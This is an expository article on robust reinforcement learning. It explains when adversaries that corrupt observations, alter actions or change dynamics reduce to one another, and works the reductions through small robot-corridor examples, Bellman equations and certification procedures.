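# When Robustness to Corrupted Observations, Altered Actions and Uncertain Dynamics Are the Same Problem in Reinforcement Learning

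## Three adversaries, and what it means to reduce one to another

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An agent often trains in a simulator and then runs on a real machine, and a policy that did very well in training can fail because the two differ. Robust reinforcement learning studies policies that hold up under such differences. It usually models them as an adversary that can disturb the agent within set limits, and judges a policy by how well it performs under the worst disturbance allowed.

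The literature mostly studies three adversaries. An observation adversary corrupts what the agent sees, an action adversary alters what the agent does, and a third, which the field calls nature, chooses the environment's dynamics. Most work considers only one of them at a time. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark *Robust Gymnasium* puts all three into one framework, attribute part of the fragility of current robust policies to this narrow focus. This is a practical problem for an engineer who has a guarantee against one adversary but expects to face another.

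### A robot and its decision process

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition kernel $P$, a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The kernel gives the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The process is called Markov because, given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on earlier states or actions.

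A small robot moves along a corridor of five cells. From west to east, they are a staircase, a floor cell, a charging dock, another floor cell and another staircase. The robot has a position sensor and a motor that accepts two commands, "west" and "east". Because the floor is slippery, the robot moves one cell in the commanded direction with probability 0.9 and stays put with probability 0.1. Reaching the dock earns a reward of 1, falling down the stairs earns 0, and either outcome ends the run. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. This MDP, without an adversary, is the nominal MDP.

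A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. Its value is the discounted sum of rewards that it earns on average from a starting state:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

The obvious policy drives towards the dock from either side. From the west cell it succeeds on the first step with probability 0.9; otherwise it tries again one step later, when the reward is discounted by a factor of 0.9. Its value from that cell therefore satisfies $V = 0.9 + 0.1\cdot 0.9\cdot V$, which gives $V = 0.9/0.91 \approx 0.989$.

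Once the policy is fixed, the actions drop out of the description and a plain Markov chain over states remains. Its transition probabilities form the induced kernel,

$$P^{\pi}(s'\mid s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

and Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes on the subject, shows that the value of a fixed policy depends only on this kernel and on the expected reward per step. Two disturbances that lead to the same induced kernel and the same expected rewards therefore have the same effect on that policy, however different they look to a mechanic.

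### Three places to interfere

In each step of the loop, the robot is in a true state, the sensor delivers a reading, the agent samples an action from its policy given that reading, the motor executes an action, and the kernel produces the next state from the true state and the executed action. Gu and colleagues place one "disruptor" between the true state and the agent, a second between the agent and the motor, and a third on the environment.

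The observation adversary $\nu$ works on the reading. When the true state is $s$, the agent sees $\nu(s)$ and acts as if it were there:

$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid \nu(s_t)),\qquad \nu(s_t)\in B(s_t)$$

The adversary changes only the robot's reading of its state $s$. The motor still carries out the chosen action, and the floor behaves as before. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced this model as the state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP. Its example is a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates and hits a wall because the coordinates are wrong. The set $B(s)$ holds the readings the adversary may show in state $s$, usually those within the sensor's error bound. Without such a limit the problem can become trivial. The adversary chooses whichever reading in $B(s)$ does the most damage over the whole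 run, whereas in ordinary sensor noise each wrong reading has a fixed probability.

Suppose the robot's sensor can confuse the west cell with the east cell, so that $B$ contains both cells for each. The adversary always shows the dock-seeking robot the opposite cell, so it drives down the stairs. Its worst-case value, the value against the strongest allowed adversary, is 0.

An action adversary leaves the reading alone and intercepts the command. The agent sees the true state and the kernel is the nominal one; what changes is the action that reaches the motor. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two versions, each with a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP) the adversary's policy $\bar\pi$ takes over with probability $\alpha$. In the noisy action-robust MDP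 (NR-MDP) the adversary's action blends into the agent's every time:

$$\text{PR: } a_t\sim(1-\alpha)\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)+\alpha\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\qquad\quad \text{NR: } a_t=(1-\alpha)\,b_t+\alpha\,\bar b_t$$

where $b_t$ is the agent's action and $\bar b_t$ the adversary's. Tessler and colleagues relate the PR version to a sudden push and the NR version to a constant force, such as the drag on a robot that is heavier than its designers assumed. NR needs actions that one can average, for instance a throttle between −1 and 1. At $\alpha=0.2$ a full-throttle command of 1 against an adversary's −1 reaches the motor as 0.6. PR works with the two-command robot as it stands. At the same $\alpha$ the adversary plays "away from the dock" whenever it gets the chance, and the dock-seeking value falls to $0.72/0.91\approx 0.791$.

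Nature, finally, works on the floor. The agent sees the true state and the motor executes the command, but the result follows a kernel about which the designer knows only that it lies in an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$:

$$s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\quad P\in\mathcal P,\qquad V^{\pi}_{\mathcal P}(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}V^{\pi}_{P}(s)$$

An MDP with such a set in place of a single kernel is a robust MDP. The set is often built from data. In Grand-Clément's example, it contains every kernel within a distance $\epsilon$ of the estimated transition frequencies. If such a set contains the true kernel with probability 95%, then the policy with the best worst-case value over the set earns at least that value with probability at least 95%. For the robot, suppose each command succeeds with an unknown probability $p$ between 0.7 and 0.95. The dock-seeking policy then has a value of $p/(0.1+0.9p)$,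 which is lowest at $p=0.7$, where it is about 0.959. Whether nature may pick a separate $p$ for each cell, known as the question of rectangularity, makes no difference in this corridor, though it can elsewhere.

Robust MDPs are by far the oldest of the three models. Grand-Clément traces them to 1973 and dates the active field from the mid-2000s. The review *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits two 2005 papers, one by Nilim and El Ghaoui and one by Iyengar, with the conditions under which dynamic programming solves robust MDPs with little more computation than an ordinary MDP needs. Action-robust MDPs followed in 2019 and the SA-MDP in 2020, by which time robust MDPs had a mature theory that users of the newer models would like to apply.

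The table gives the value from the west cell of three simple policies, under each disturbance at the strengths above.

| Policy | Nominal | Sensor confuses the two cells | PR adversary, α = 0.2 | Floor, p from 0.7 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive towards the dock | 0.989 | 0 | 0.791 | 0.959 |
| Toss a fair coin for the direction | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.396 | 0.479 |
| Always drive east | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.791 | 0.959 |

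The dock-seeking robot's certified value of 0.959 holds on every admissible floor, but it guarantees nothing if the sensor mixes up the two cells. The coin toss is about half as good when the sensor works, but a bad sensor doesn't make it worse because it ignores the reading. "Always drive east" also ignores the reading and looks perfect from the west cell, but its value from the east cell is 0 even when nobody interferes.

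### Four claims that go by the name of equivalence

The literature seems to disagree about whether these models are the same, but the two main positions are both correct because they make different claims. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* identifies one mechanism behind all of them, since the agent faces altered transition probabilities whether an adversary changes the dynamics, the action or the observation. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their model from a robust MDP, in which the agent sees the true state and the environment changes, because in theirs the environment stays the same. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) addresses the same confusion between game theory and reinforcement learning and proposes a test that also applies here: a correspondence is exact only if a map between the two models preserves the value of what the players do, and therefore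 the solutions. Applied to adversaries, this test separates four claims.

The weakest exact claim is that, for one fixed policy $\pi$, there is a set of kernels, which may depend on $\pi$, whose worst-case value equals the value of $\pi$ under the original adversary. If the robot follows its dock-seeking policy, the worst-case value is 0 both with a sensor that confuses the two cells and with a floor that can reverse the robot's commands. If the robot always drives east, the sensor adversary has no effect and the value from the west cell stays at 0.989, but the reversing floor still sends the robot down the stairs. For this second policy, the set that matches the sensor adversary contains only the nominal kernel.

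A stronger claim is that a single set, chosen before the policy is known, gives the right worst-case value for every $\pi$. The PR adversary on the robot is an example, since we can replace the motor that alters commands with a floor that, with probability 0.2, moves the robot as if it had received a command chosen by nature. This floor reproduces every entry in the PR column and would do the same for any other policy. For any PR-MDP, Tessler and colleagues define such a set of kernels and rewards, which depends only on $\alpha$ and the nominal MDP. Equality for one policy is enough to carry over a certificate for that policy, while equality for every policy also allows training against the translated adversary, because both problems then rank policies the same way.

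A cover is a weaker relation than equality. It replaces the adversary with a stronger one, so the worst-case value is the same or lower, and any guarantee against the stronger adversary also holds against the original. A guarantee against the original may not hold against the stronger one. In an example from Grand-Clément, one unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1 governs the transitions out of two states, and the worst case for the policy is $p=1$ in one state and $p=0$ in the other. The run starts in either state with equal chance, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and only the first decision counts. The best policy guarantees 1/4, because nature must use the same $p$ in both states. Giving each state its own parameter is a valid cover, since the new set contains the old one. But the same policy then guarantees only −1/4, and no policy guarantees more than 0.

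In computer science, a reduction is also a procedure that turns each instance of one decision problem into an instance of another with the same yes-or-no answer. This kind of reduction compares how hard problems are to solve and does not transfer a safety guarantee from one adversary to another. Grand-Clément reduces the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether some route through a network visits every node once and returns to its start, to evaluating a policy in a robust MDP. Each node becomes a state, and nature chooses the transition probabilities along the existing links from a suitable set. The only reward is 1 for each time step at the starting node, so the worst case is to stay away from it as long as possible. The network has a Hamiltonian cycle exactly when the worst-case return equals $1/(1-\gamma^{n})$ for $n$ nodes, about 1.54 for ten nodes at $\gamma=0.9$. So evaluating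 one fixed policy over a general uncertainty set can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast algorithm.

Some computational reductions preserve values. When nature can choose separately in each state, Grand-Clément turns the evaluation of a fixed policy into an ordinary MDP in which nature is the agent, the transition kernels are its actions, and the rewards have the opposite sign. The optimal value of this MDP is minus the policy's worst-case value, and standard algorithms can compute it.

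### The order of work

Anyone who wants to apply a guarantee against one adversary to another should first specify both adversaries in full. This means giving the sets $B(s)$ for corrupted observations, $\alpha$ and the type of mixing for altered actions, or the set $\mathcal P$ for uncertain dynamics, along with what the agent sees in each case. A phrase like "robust to 10% perturbations" does not specify any of these.

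The next step is to fix the policy, since equality is easiest to get in that case, and translate the expected adversary into the set of kernels it can induce. If the certified set contains all of them and the rewards match, the guarantee also holds against that adversary. The translation requires the nominal kernel, which a designer with only a simulator or a log of past runs may not have in explicit form. Garrido-Merchán warns more generally that a reduction valid for planning with a known model may not be usable for learning from samples.

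It also matters whether the policy may still change. Retraining, fine-tuning or learning during deployment can each break an equality that held for only one policy, so a designer who expects them needs either a set that works for every policy or a cover. Garrido-Merchán describes the same problem in games, where an agent may treat its opponents as part of the environment while their strategies stay fixed, but not once they learn.

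Once a cover is found, the next step is to measure the slack, which is how far the covering adversary's worst case lies below the true one. In Grand-Clément's two-state example the slack is 1/2, with rewards between −1 and 1. The last step is to test the actual policy by attacking it with the expected kind of disturbance. Gu and colleagues' Robust-Gymnasium benchmark has more than sixty tasks for this, though not every task supports every kind of disturbance. An attack can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as what the attacker found, so a test can refute a translated guarantee but cannot replace it.

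## With the policy fixed: turning a corrupted sensor into a set of transition kernels

Suppose training is over and the policy $\pi$ is fixed. Its sensor may err within known limits $B(s)$, but the available guarantee or verification software deals with uncertain transitions. Because the policy is fixed, we can translate the sensor error exactly into a set of transition kernels, by hand if the MDP is small.

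### Merging the sensor's error into the policy

The derivation starts with a memoryless policy, whose action probabilities depend only on the current reading. Zhang and colleagues similarly restrict the adversary $\nu$ to choosing the reading from the true state alone, using the same deterministic rule at every step. Many known attacks fit this description because the attacked network's weights stay frozen during deployment and the same input leads to the same perturbation.

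In state $s$ the attacked agent plays action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid\nu(s))$. An observer who knows the true states but has never heard of the adversary would simply see an agent with a different policy:

$$(\pi\circ\nu)(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid\nu(s))$$

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) also describes attacked agents this way. If the adversary picks the reading $\hat s$ with probability $\nu(\hat s\mid s)$, the merged policy is the average $\sum_{\hat s}\nu(\hat s\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid\hat s)$. In the corridor, merging the dock-seeking policy with the sensor that swaps the two floor cells gives a policy that drives towards the nearest stairs.

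The merged policy runs in the undisturbed MDP, so the standard theory applies to it. This gives Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues, a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\nu(s))\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s')\big]$$

The reading $\nu(s)$ appears only inside the policy. The kernel and the reward still take the true state $s$.

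### Collecting the kernels

The induced kernel has one row of next-state probabilities for each state. The adversary controls the row of state $s$ only through the reading it shows there, so the rows available in $s$ are

$$\mathcal K^{\pi}_s=\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\;:\;\hat s\in B(s)\Big\}$$

If $B(s)$ contains three readings, there are at most three rows, and fewer if the policy treats some of the readings alike.

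The next step is to show that nature may combine these rows freely across states. Grand-Clément defines a set of kernels as s-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product of sets, one for each state. Pick any row from each $\mathcal K^{\pi}_s$. Each row comes from some reading in $B(s)$, and an adversary that shows exactly these readings is allowed, because $B$ restricts every state separately. In the other direction, every allowed $\nu$ yields one row per state from these sets. Therefore

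$$\mathcal K^{\pi}=\prod_{s\in S}\mathcal K^{\pi}_s$$

and the induced kernel set is s-rectangular. It also defines a robust MDP with a single action, "follow $\pi$", since the policy's choices are already averaged into the rows.

Each row needs its own expected reward,

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,r(s,a,s')$$

In the corridor, the row determines the reward, because the reward depends only on the cell where the robot arrives. In general, the row does not determine the reward. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which actions have no effect on the transitions, and the sensor can confuse two states with opposite rewards. Every reading then leads to the same row. A set of kernels without rewards would contain only the nominal kernel, so the sensor would appear harmless,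 although a wrong reading can make the agent choose the wrong action every time. Nature therefore has to choose a row and its reward as a pair. If it chose them separately, it could combine the transitions of one reading with the reward of another, which would give a cover instead of an exact reduction.

Once rewards are included, the worst-case value of $\pi$ over this set equals its worst-case value against the observation adversary. Under a given $\nu$, the agent follows each sequence of states with the same probability as the Markov chain with the corresponding kernel, so the chance of ever falling down the stairs is also the same for both.

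Software that verifies Markov chains can work with such properties. In *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems*, Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis (2021) combine an MDP with a deterministic memoryless policy into a Markov chain. They call this chain robust if the probability of a desired property drops by at most $\delta$ for every chain in a given set. They evaluate sets of all chains whose selected transition probabilities lie within $\epsilon$ of the original ones. They leave aside attackers who change the policy's action, noting that this would instead make the chain jump from one set of probabilities to another. A sensor adversary causes such jumps because $\mathcal K^{\pi}_s$ is a short list of separate rows, with nothing in between unless the adversary randomizes. For a property with a deadline, such as reaching the dock within ten steps, the worst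 reading may also depend on the time left, in which case the state has to include a clock.

### Finding the worst adversary

A hundred states with five possible readings each allow $5^{100}$ adversaries, far too many to try. Lemma 1 of Zhang and colleagues avoids the search by treating the adversary as the learner. Since $\pi$ is frozen, the adversary can regard the agent as part of its environment and faces an ordinary MDP:

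- The states are those of the original MDP.
- An action is a reading $\hat s$ to show to the agent.
- The next state follows the row $\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)P(\cdot\mid s,a)$.
- The reward is minus the agent's expected reward, except that a reading outside $B(s)$ costs the adversary a large penalty.

The penalty only has to be large enough that the adversary never gains by breaking the limits. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the agent's discounted return is at most $1/(1-0.9)=10$, so any penalty above 10 is enough. An optimal policy of this MDP is a strongest adversary against $\pi$. The construction matches Grand-Clément's evaluation MDP for robust problems, where nature chooses among the few rows of $\mathcal K^{\pi}_s$ in each state.

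An adversary attacking a fixed memoryless policy faces an ordinary finite MDP, which always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. An adversary that remembers the whole run or randomizes can therefore do no more damage than the best fixed table assigning a reading to each state. One such table is the most damaging for every starting state at once. Zhang and colleagues left adversaries with memory or changing rules to future work, but excluding them doesn't change the worst case for a fixed memoryless policy.

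Theorem 2 gives the equation for the resulting worst-case value. Define an operator $\mathcal L$ that takes an estimate $V$ of the values and returns a new one:

$$(\mathcal L V)(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

The worst-case value is the only $V$ that $\mathcal L$ leaves unchanged. To see why repeated application leads there, take two estimates that differ by at most $d$ in any state. For each reading, the bracketed averages then differ by at most $\gamma d$, and so do their minima. Each application therefore shrinks the distance to the solution by a factor of $\gamma$ or better, which makes $\mathcal L$ a contraction. Zhang and colleagues turn this into an evaluation procedure:

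1. Set $V(s)=0$ for every state.
2. Go to a state $s$ and, for each reading $\hat s\in B(s)$, compute $\rho^{\pi}(s,\hat s)$ plus $\gamma$ times the average of $V$ over the next states, using the row that belongs to $\hat s$.
3. Replace $V(s)$ by the smallest of these numbers and record how much it changed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all states. This completes one sweep.
5. Start another sweep unless the largest change in the last one was below a chosen tolerance.
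6. Report $V$. The reading that gives the minimum in each state is the worst adversary.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the initial error is at most 10, and 66 sweeps bring it below 0.01. At $\gamma=0.99$, the same precision can take 917 sweeps. If the last sweep changes the estimates by at most $\epsilon$, the remaining error can be as large as $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $9\epsilon$ at $\gamma=0.9$. If no reward is negative, the estimates start below the true worst-case value and rise towards it. Each estimate is then a lower bound, so the engineer can stop at any time with a certificate that is too cautious but still valid.

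Most robots have too many states for such a table. For these cases, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, applied Lemma 1 by training a second neural network as the adversary, whose reward is the negative of the agent's. Training it requires running the agent but not access to the agent's weights. They tested the attack on four simulated robots. An agent for the four-legged Ant had an average reward of 5,687 without an attack, 268 under the strongest earlier attack and −872 under the learned one. The earlier attack nearly stopped the agents, whereas the learned adversary made them move in the wrong direction. Another Ant agent, trained to act similarly on similar readings, fell from 4,292 to 2,511. Unlike the table computation, a learned attack gives no certificate.

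### One state and two actions

We can see how the set of transition kernels depends on the policy by looking at a single state. In state $x$, action $a_1$ reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and action $a_2$ with probability 0.2. Otherwise the attempt fails. The sensor may report either $x$ or another state, $y$, so $B(x)=\{x,y\}$.

The first policy plays $a_1$ with probability 0.95 when it reads $x$ and 0.6 when it reads $y$. Its chance of success in $x$ is

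$$0.95\cdot0.9+0.05\cdot0.2=0.865\qquad\text{or}\qquad0.6\cdot0.9+0.4\cdot0.2=0.62$$

depending on the reading. An adversary that shows $y$ in some fraction of cases can produce any probability in between, but the worst case remains 0.62.

The second policy plays $a_1$ with probability 0.7 whatever it observes, so it succeeds with probability $0.7\cdot0.9+0.3\cdot0.2=0.69$ and the adversary has no influence. The first policy does better than this when the sensor works but worse under worst-case corruption. The sensor, the nominal kernel and $B(x)$ are the same for both policies, but the first policy's transition set covers success probabilities from 0.62 to 0.865, while the second's is a single point. Swapping the two sets would overstate the first policy's guarantee by 0.07 and understate the second's by the same amount.

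Suppose a failed attempt leaves the agent in $x$ to try again, the reward at the goal is 1, and $\gamma=0.9$. Each sweep of evaluation for the first policy then sets $V$ to the smaller of $0.865+0.1215\,V$ and $0.62+0.342\,V$. The second expression, which corresponds to the reading $y$, is smaller in every sweep. Starting from $V=0$, the estimates are 0.62, 0.832, 0.905 and 0.929, and they approach $0.62/0.658\approx0.942$.

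Adding a penalty for an action shows why rows and rewards must stay paired. Suppose again that a failure ends the run, and that the agent loses 0.3 in reward each time it plays $a_1$. The first policy then earns $0.865-0.285=0.58$ on average with the correct reading and $0.62-0.18=0.44$ with the reading $y$. If nature could combine the lower success rate with the higher average penalty, the policy would earn only $0.62-0.285=0.335$, but no reading produces this combination.

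### A bias that all states share

The product form depends on the adversary being able to choose the reading in each state separately. A sensor mounted slightly off-centre makes the same error in every state, so the set of kernels it can induce is not s-rectangular. The same is true of Grand-Clément's two-state example with a shared $p$.

Suppose a robot must get through cell 2 and then cell 3, each with the two actions and success rates of the previous example, and that any failure ends the run. The policy plays $a_1$ with probability 0.95 when it reads cell 2 or cell 4, and with probability 0.6 when it reads cell 3. The technician installed the sensor so that it reads either correctly or one cell too high, and nobody knows which. The readings are 2 and 3 in the first case, and 3 and 4 in the second. In both cases the robot reads 3 exactly once, so it gets through both cells with probability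 $0.865\cdot0.62\approx0.536$.

The induced kernel set allows the error to differ between cells, so nature can show "3" both times, which gives $0.62^2\approx0.384$. The product set is therefore a cover for the biased sensor, with a slack of 0.15.

When only a few biases are possible, the engineer can compute the worst case exactly, without rectangularity, by evaluating the merged policy for each bias in the nominal MDP and keeping the lowest value. If the offset can take any value in an interval, testing a few values doesn't prove anything about the ones in between, and the product set may be the better choice despite its slack. A limit on the number of false readings per run also couples the adversary's choices, this time across steps. Extending the state with the number of false readings the adversary has left restores the product form.

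### An agent with memory

Many policies use more than the current reading. Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed that an agent facing a fixed observation adversary has to solve a partially observable MDP, in which past readings help it infer the true state. In a small grid world, they computed a controller with eight memory states that earned a nearly perfect reward against an adversary that had ruined the memoryless policy.

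For an agent that remembers past readings, a set of transition rows for each state is no longer well defined. In one of the examples of Kaplowitz and colleagues, the sensor can confuse states $s_1$ and $s_2$ but cannot disguise $s_3$, which always leads to $s_1$. An agent that remembers having just read $s_3$ knows that it is in $s_1$ and can ignore a false reading of $s_2$. If it reached $s_1$ some other way, that reading may mislead it. The transitions the adversary can cause from $s_1$ therefore depend on what the agent remembers.

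The remedy is to put the memory into the state. Let $m$ be the content of the memory and $f$ the rule that updates it. In the pair $(s,m)$ the adversary chooses a reading $\hat s\in B(s)$, and the row becomes

$$K\big((s',m')\mid(s,m)\big)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid m,\hat s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathbf 1\big[m'=f(m,\hat s,a)\big]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the update really leads to $m'$ and 0 otherwise. The product now runs over pairs, and the merging argument, Lemma 1 and the evaluation procedure apply as before. A grid of 100 cells with the eight-state controller has 800 pairs, which is still easy to evaluate. The controller needs this evaluation, because its good result holds against one particular adversary, and a new adversary can adapt to the frozen controller.

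The reduction over pairs assumes an adversary that knows $m$. This fits the game that Kaplowitz and colleagues study, in which the adversary observes the true state and every reading and action, and can therefore work out the memory. If the adversary has less information, the set still contains every kernel it can produce, but may also contain some it cannot. When the policy is a recurrent neural network, its memory is a vector of real numbers, so the pairs can no longer be listed. A trained adversary can still attack such a policy, but it may miss the worst case if it uses only the true state.

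### What a change to the policy invalidates

The induced kernel set can also show whether an existing guarantee against uncertain dynamics covers a faulty sensor. Suppose the first policy of the two-action example is certified for floors on which $a_1$ succeeds with probability 0.6 to 0.95 and $a_2$ with probability 0.1 to 0.3. With correct readings, its success rate on these floors ranges from $0.95\cdot0.6+0.05\cdot0.1=0.575$ to 0.9175. Sensor error on the nominal floor gives success rates of 0.62 to 0.865, which lie inside this range, so the certificate also covers that error. It doesn't cover both disturbances together, because on the worst floor with the reading $y$ the success rate is $0.6\cdot0.6+0.4\cdot0.1=0.4$.

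Suppose the engineer retrains the policy because $a_2$ turns out to work better in $y$, and the probability of $a_1$ at the reading $y$ drops from 0.6 to 0.1. The nominal success rate in $x$ is still 0.865, and the floor certificate still guarantees 0.575. But if the sensor reports $y$ while the robot is in $x$, the robot now succeeds with probability $0.1\cdot0.9+0.9\cdot0.2=0.27$, far below that guarantee. Changing the policy at the reading $y$ has altered the transition set in $x$, and neither a test in $x$ with a working sensor nor a renewed floor certificate would reveal it.

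The set is therefore valid only for the policy used to compute it, and must be recomputed after every retraining. With a tabular policy, a change at reading $\hat s$ affects the rows for all states $s$ whose $B(s)$ contains $\hat s$, so only those rows need updating before the values are recomputed. With a neural network, a single training step can change the action probabilities at every reading and so make the whole set out of date. A new estimate of the nominal kernel or a replacement sensor with a larger error also requires recomputing the whole set.

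The set doesn't help choose the next policy either, because its robust MDP has only one action. That problem is harder. Zhang and colleagues found that the best memoryless policy may need to randomize, and that a policy that is best from every state may not exist. They also bounded the loss for a given policy by how much its action probabilities vary within each $B(s)$, so checking that variation is a quick first test after a small update. A certificate should name the exact policy version, kernel, rewards and sets $B(s)$ used to compute it.

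## Replacing an observation adversary with an action adversary

If a robot's policy is trained and certified against an adversary that alters its actions, the guarantee can also cover a faulty sensor, because a false reading harms the robot only by changing what it does. The engineer has to work out how strong an action adversary must be to do everything the sensor error can do, and then check whether the guarantee covers an adversary that strong.

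The transition rows and expected rewards of a memoryless policy depend on the reading $\hat s$ only through the action probabilities $\pi(a\mid\hat s)$. In each state, the observation adversary therefore in effect chooses from a set of action distributions,

$$D(s)=\{\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s):\hat s\in B(s)\}$$

If it picks its readings at random, as in the model of Qiaoben and colleagues, it can also reach the averages of these distributions.

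In both models the reward depends on the true state and the executed action, so two disturbances that produce the same action probabilities also produce the same expected reward. The rewards therefore need no separate treatment, except when they penalize the agent's command, for example to limit how often it commands full throttle. An action adversary makes the executed action differ from the command, whereas a sensor error doesn't.

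### Searching over action distributions

In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) used this idea to define a decision problem for the adversary, the policy perturbation MDP. It works like the MDP for finding the worst readings, except that the adversary chooses the agent's action distribution directly instead of choosing a reading. If no reading in $B(s)$ produces that distribution, the adversary's reward is minus infinity.

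Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal policy of this MDP is the most damaging behaviour that sensor errors can force on the agent. For a fixed policy, this reduces an observation adversary exactly to an action adversary limited to $D(s)$. Because $D(s)$ depends on the policy, it changes with retraining, as the induced kernels do.

Solving this MDP directly is hard, because the adversary would have to know which action distributions the readings in $B(s)$ can produce. Sun and colleagues therefore use a "director", trained by reinforcement learning, to pick a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and an "actor" to search $B(s)$ for the reading that shifts them furthest that way. The adversary loses nothing by considering only the furthest shifts. If two policies differ in a single state, the value changes monotonically as one is blended into the other, so no blend does more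 damage than the worse of the two.

The director's problem is much smaller than the search over readings because an Atari game has at most 18 actions, while a reading is a whole image. On the game Pong, Sun and colleagues allowed changes of 0.0002 to pixel values between 0 and 1. An adversary that learned to choose readings directly lowered the agent's score only from 21 to 20. With the same number of training steps, their method lowered it to −21, the worst possible score. The Ant agent with smoothed actions, which had kept a reward of 2,511 against the directly learned adversary, fell to −1,296. On another simulated robot, HalfCheetah, the direct search did slightly more damage. Their method needs access to the agent's network. It also solves the actor's problem only approximately, so these results are lower bounds on the possible damage.

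Sun and colleagues describe policy perturbation as a framework that "unifies observation attacks and action attacks". Both attacks do replace the agent's action distribution with another. But a guarantee depends on which distributions the adversary can produce, and the PR and NR adversaries can produce a different set from the one a faulty sensor can.

### How large α must be

In a PR-MDP, the adversary takes over with probability $\alpha$ and plays any distribution $\mu$ it likes. It can imitate the reading $\hat s$ in state $s$ if some $\mu$ satisfies

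$$\pi(a\mid\hat s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\mu(a)\quad\text{for every action }a$$

Solving for $\mu$ gives $\mu(a)=[\pi(a\mid\hat s)-(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)]/\alpha$. These numbers always add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution as long as none is negative. This means that $\pi(a\mid\hat s)$ must be at least $(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)$. Dividing by $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the condition that $\alpha$ must be at least

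$$\alpha^*=\max_{s}\;\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\max_{a:\,\pi(a\mid s)>0}\left[1-\frac{\pi(a\mid\hat s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\right]$$

If a PR guarantee for the policy uses an $\alpha$ of at least $\alpha^*$, the PR adversary can reproduce the effect of every admissible sensor error in every state, so the guarantee also holds under those errors. The argument still works when $\alpha$ exceeds $\alpha^*$, because the adversary can play the agent's own policy with the extra probability. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\alpha^*$, the guaranteed value may still hold under sensor errors, but this argument does not prove it.

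In the two-action example, the policy plays $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05 in state $x$, and with 0.6 and 0.4 when the sensor shows $y$. The probability of $a_1$ falls by a factor of $0.6/0.95$, so $\alpha$ must be at least $1-0.6/0.95\approx0.368$, slightly more than the total variation distance of 0.35 between the two distributions. The probability of $a_2$ rises, so it adds no constraint. At the smallest allowed $\alpha$, the worst PR adversary plays $a_2$ whenever it takes over, and the chance of success in $x$ is $0.632\cdot0.865+0.368\cdot0.2\approx0.62$. This equals the worst case for the faulty sensor, so the cover is tight here.

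The PR budget is never smaller than the total variation distance and can be much larger, because it depends on the relative drop in each action's probability. Suppose a policy brakes with probability 0.01 in some state and never brakes at one of the false readings. The total variation distance can be as small as 0.01, but $\alpha^*$ is 1. The budget also depends on the direction of the error. If the robot is in $y$ and the sensor shows $x$, the probability of $a_2$ falls from 0.4 to 0.05, which requires $\alpha=0.875$, although the total variation distance is still 0.35.

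Covering a sensor that can confuse $x$ and $y$ both ways therefore requires a PR guarantee at strength 0.875. At that strength, the PR adversary can lower the chance of success in $x$ to $0.125\cdot0.865+0.875\cdot0.2\approx0.28$, whereas the sensor error can lower it only to 0.62. Tessler and colleagues mention a state-dependent strength $\alpha(s)$ as a possible extension. Setting it to 0.37 in $x$ and 0.875 in $y$ would avoid this extra drop.

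Slack also appears when there are more than two actions. Suppose the robot has a third action that always fails and that the policy never plays. The sensor error still can't bring the success rate below 0.62, because no reading makes the policy choose that action. But the PR adversary can play the third action whenever it takes over, which lowers the success rate to $0.632\cdot0.865\approx0.55$.

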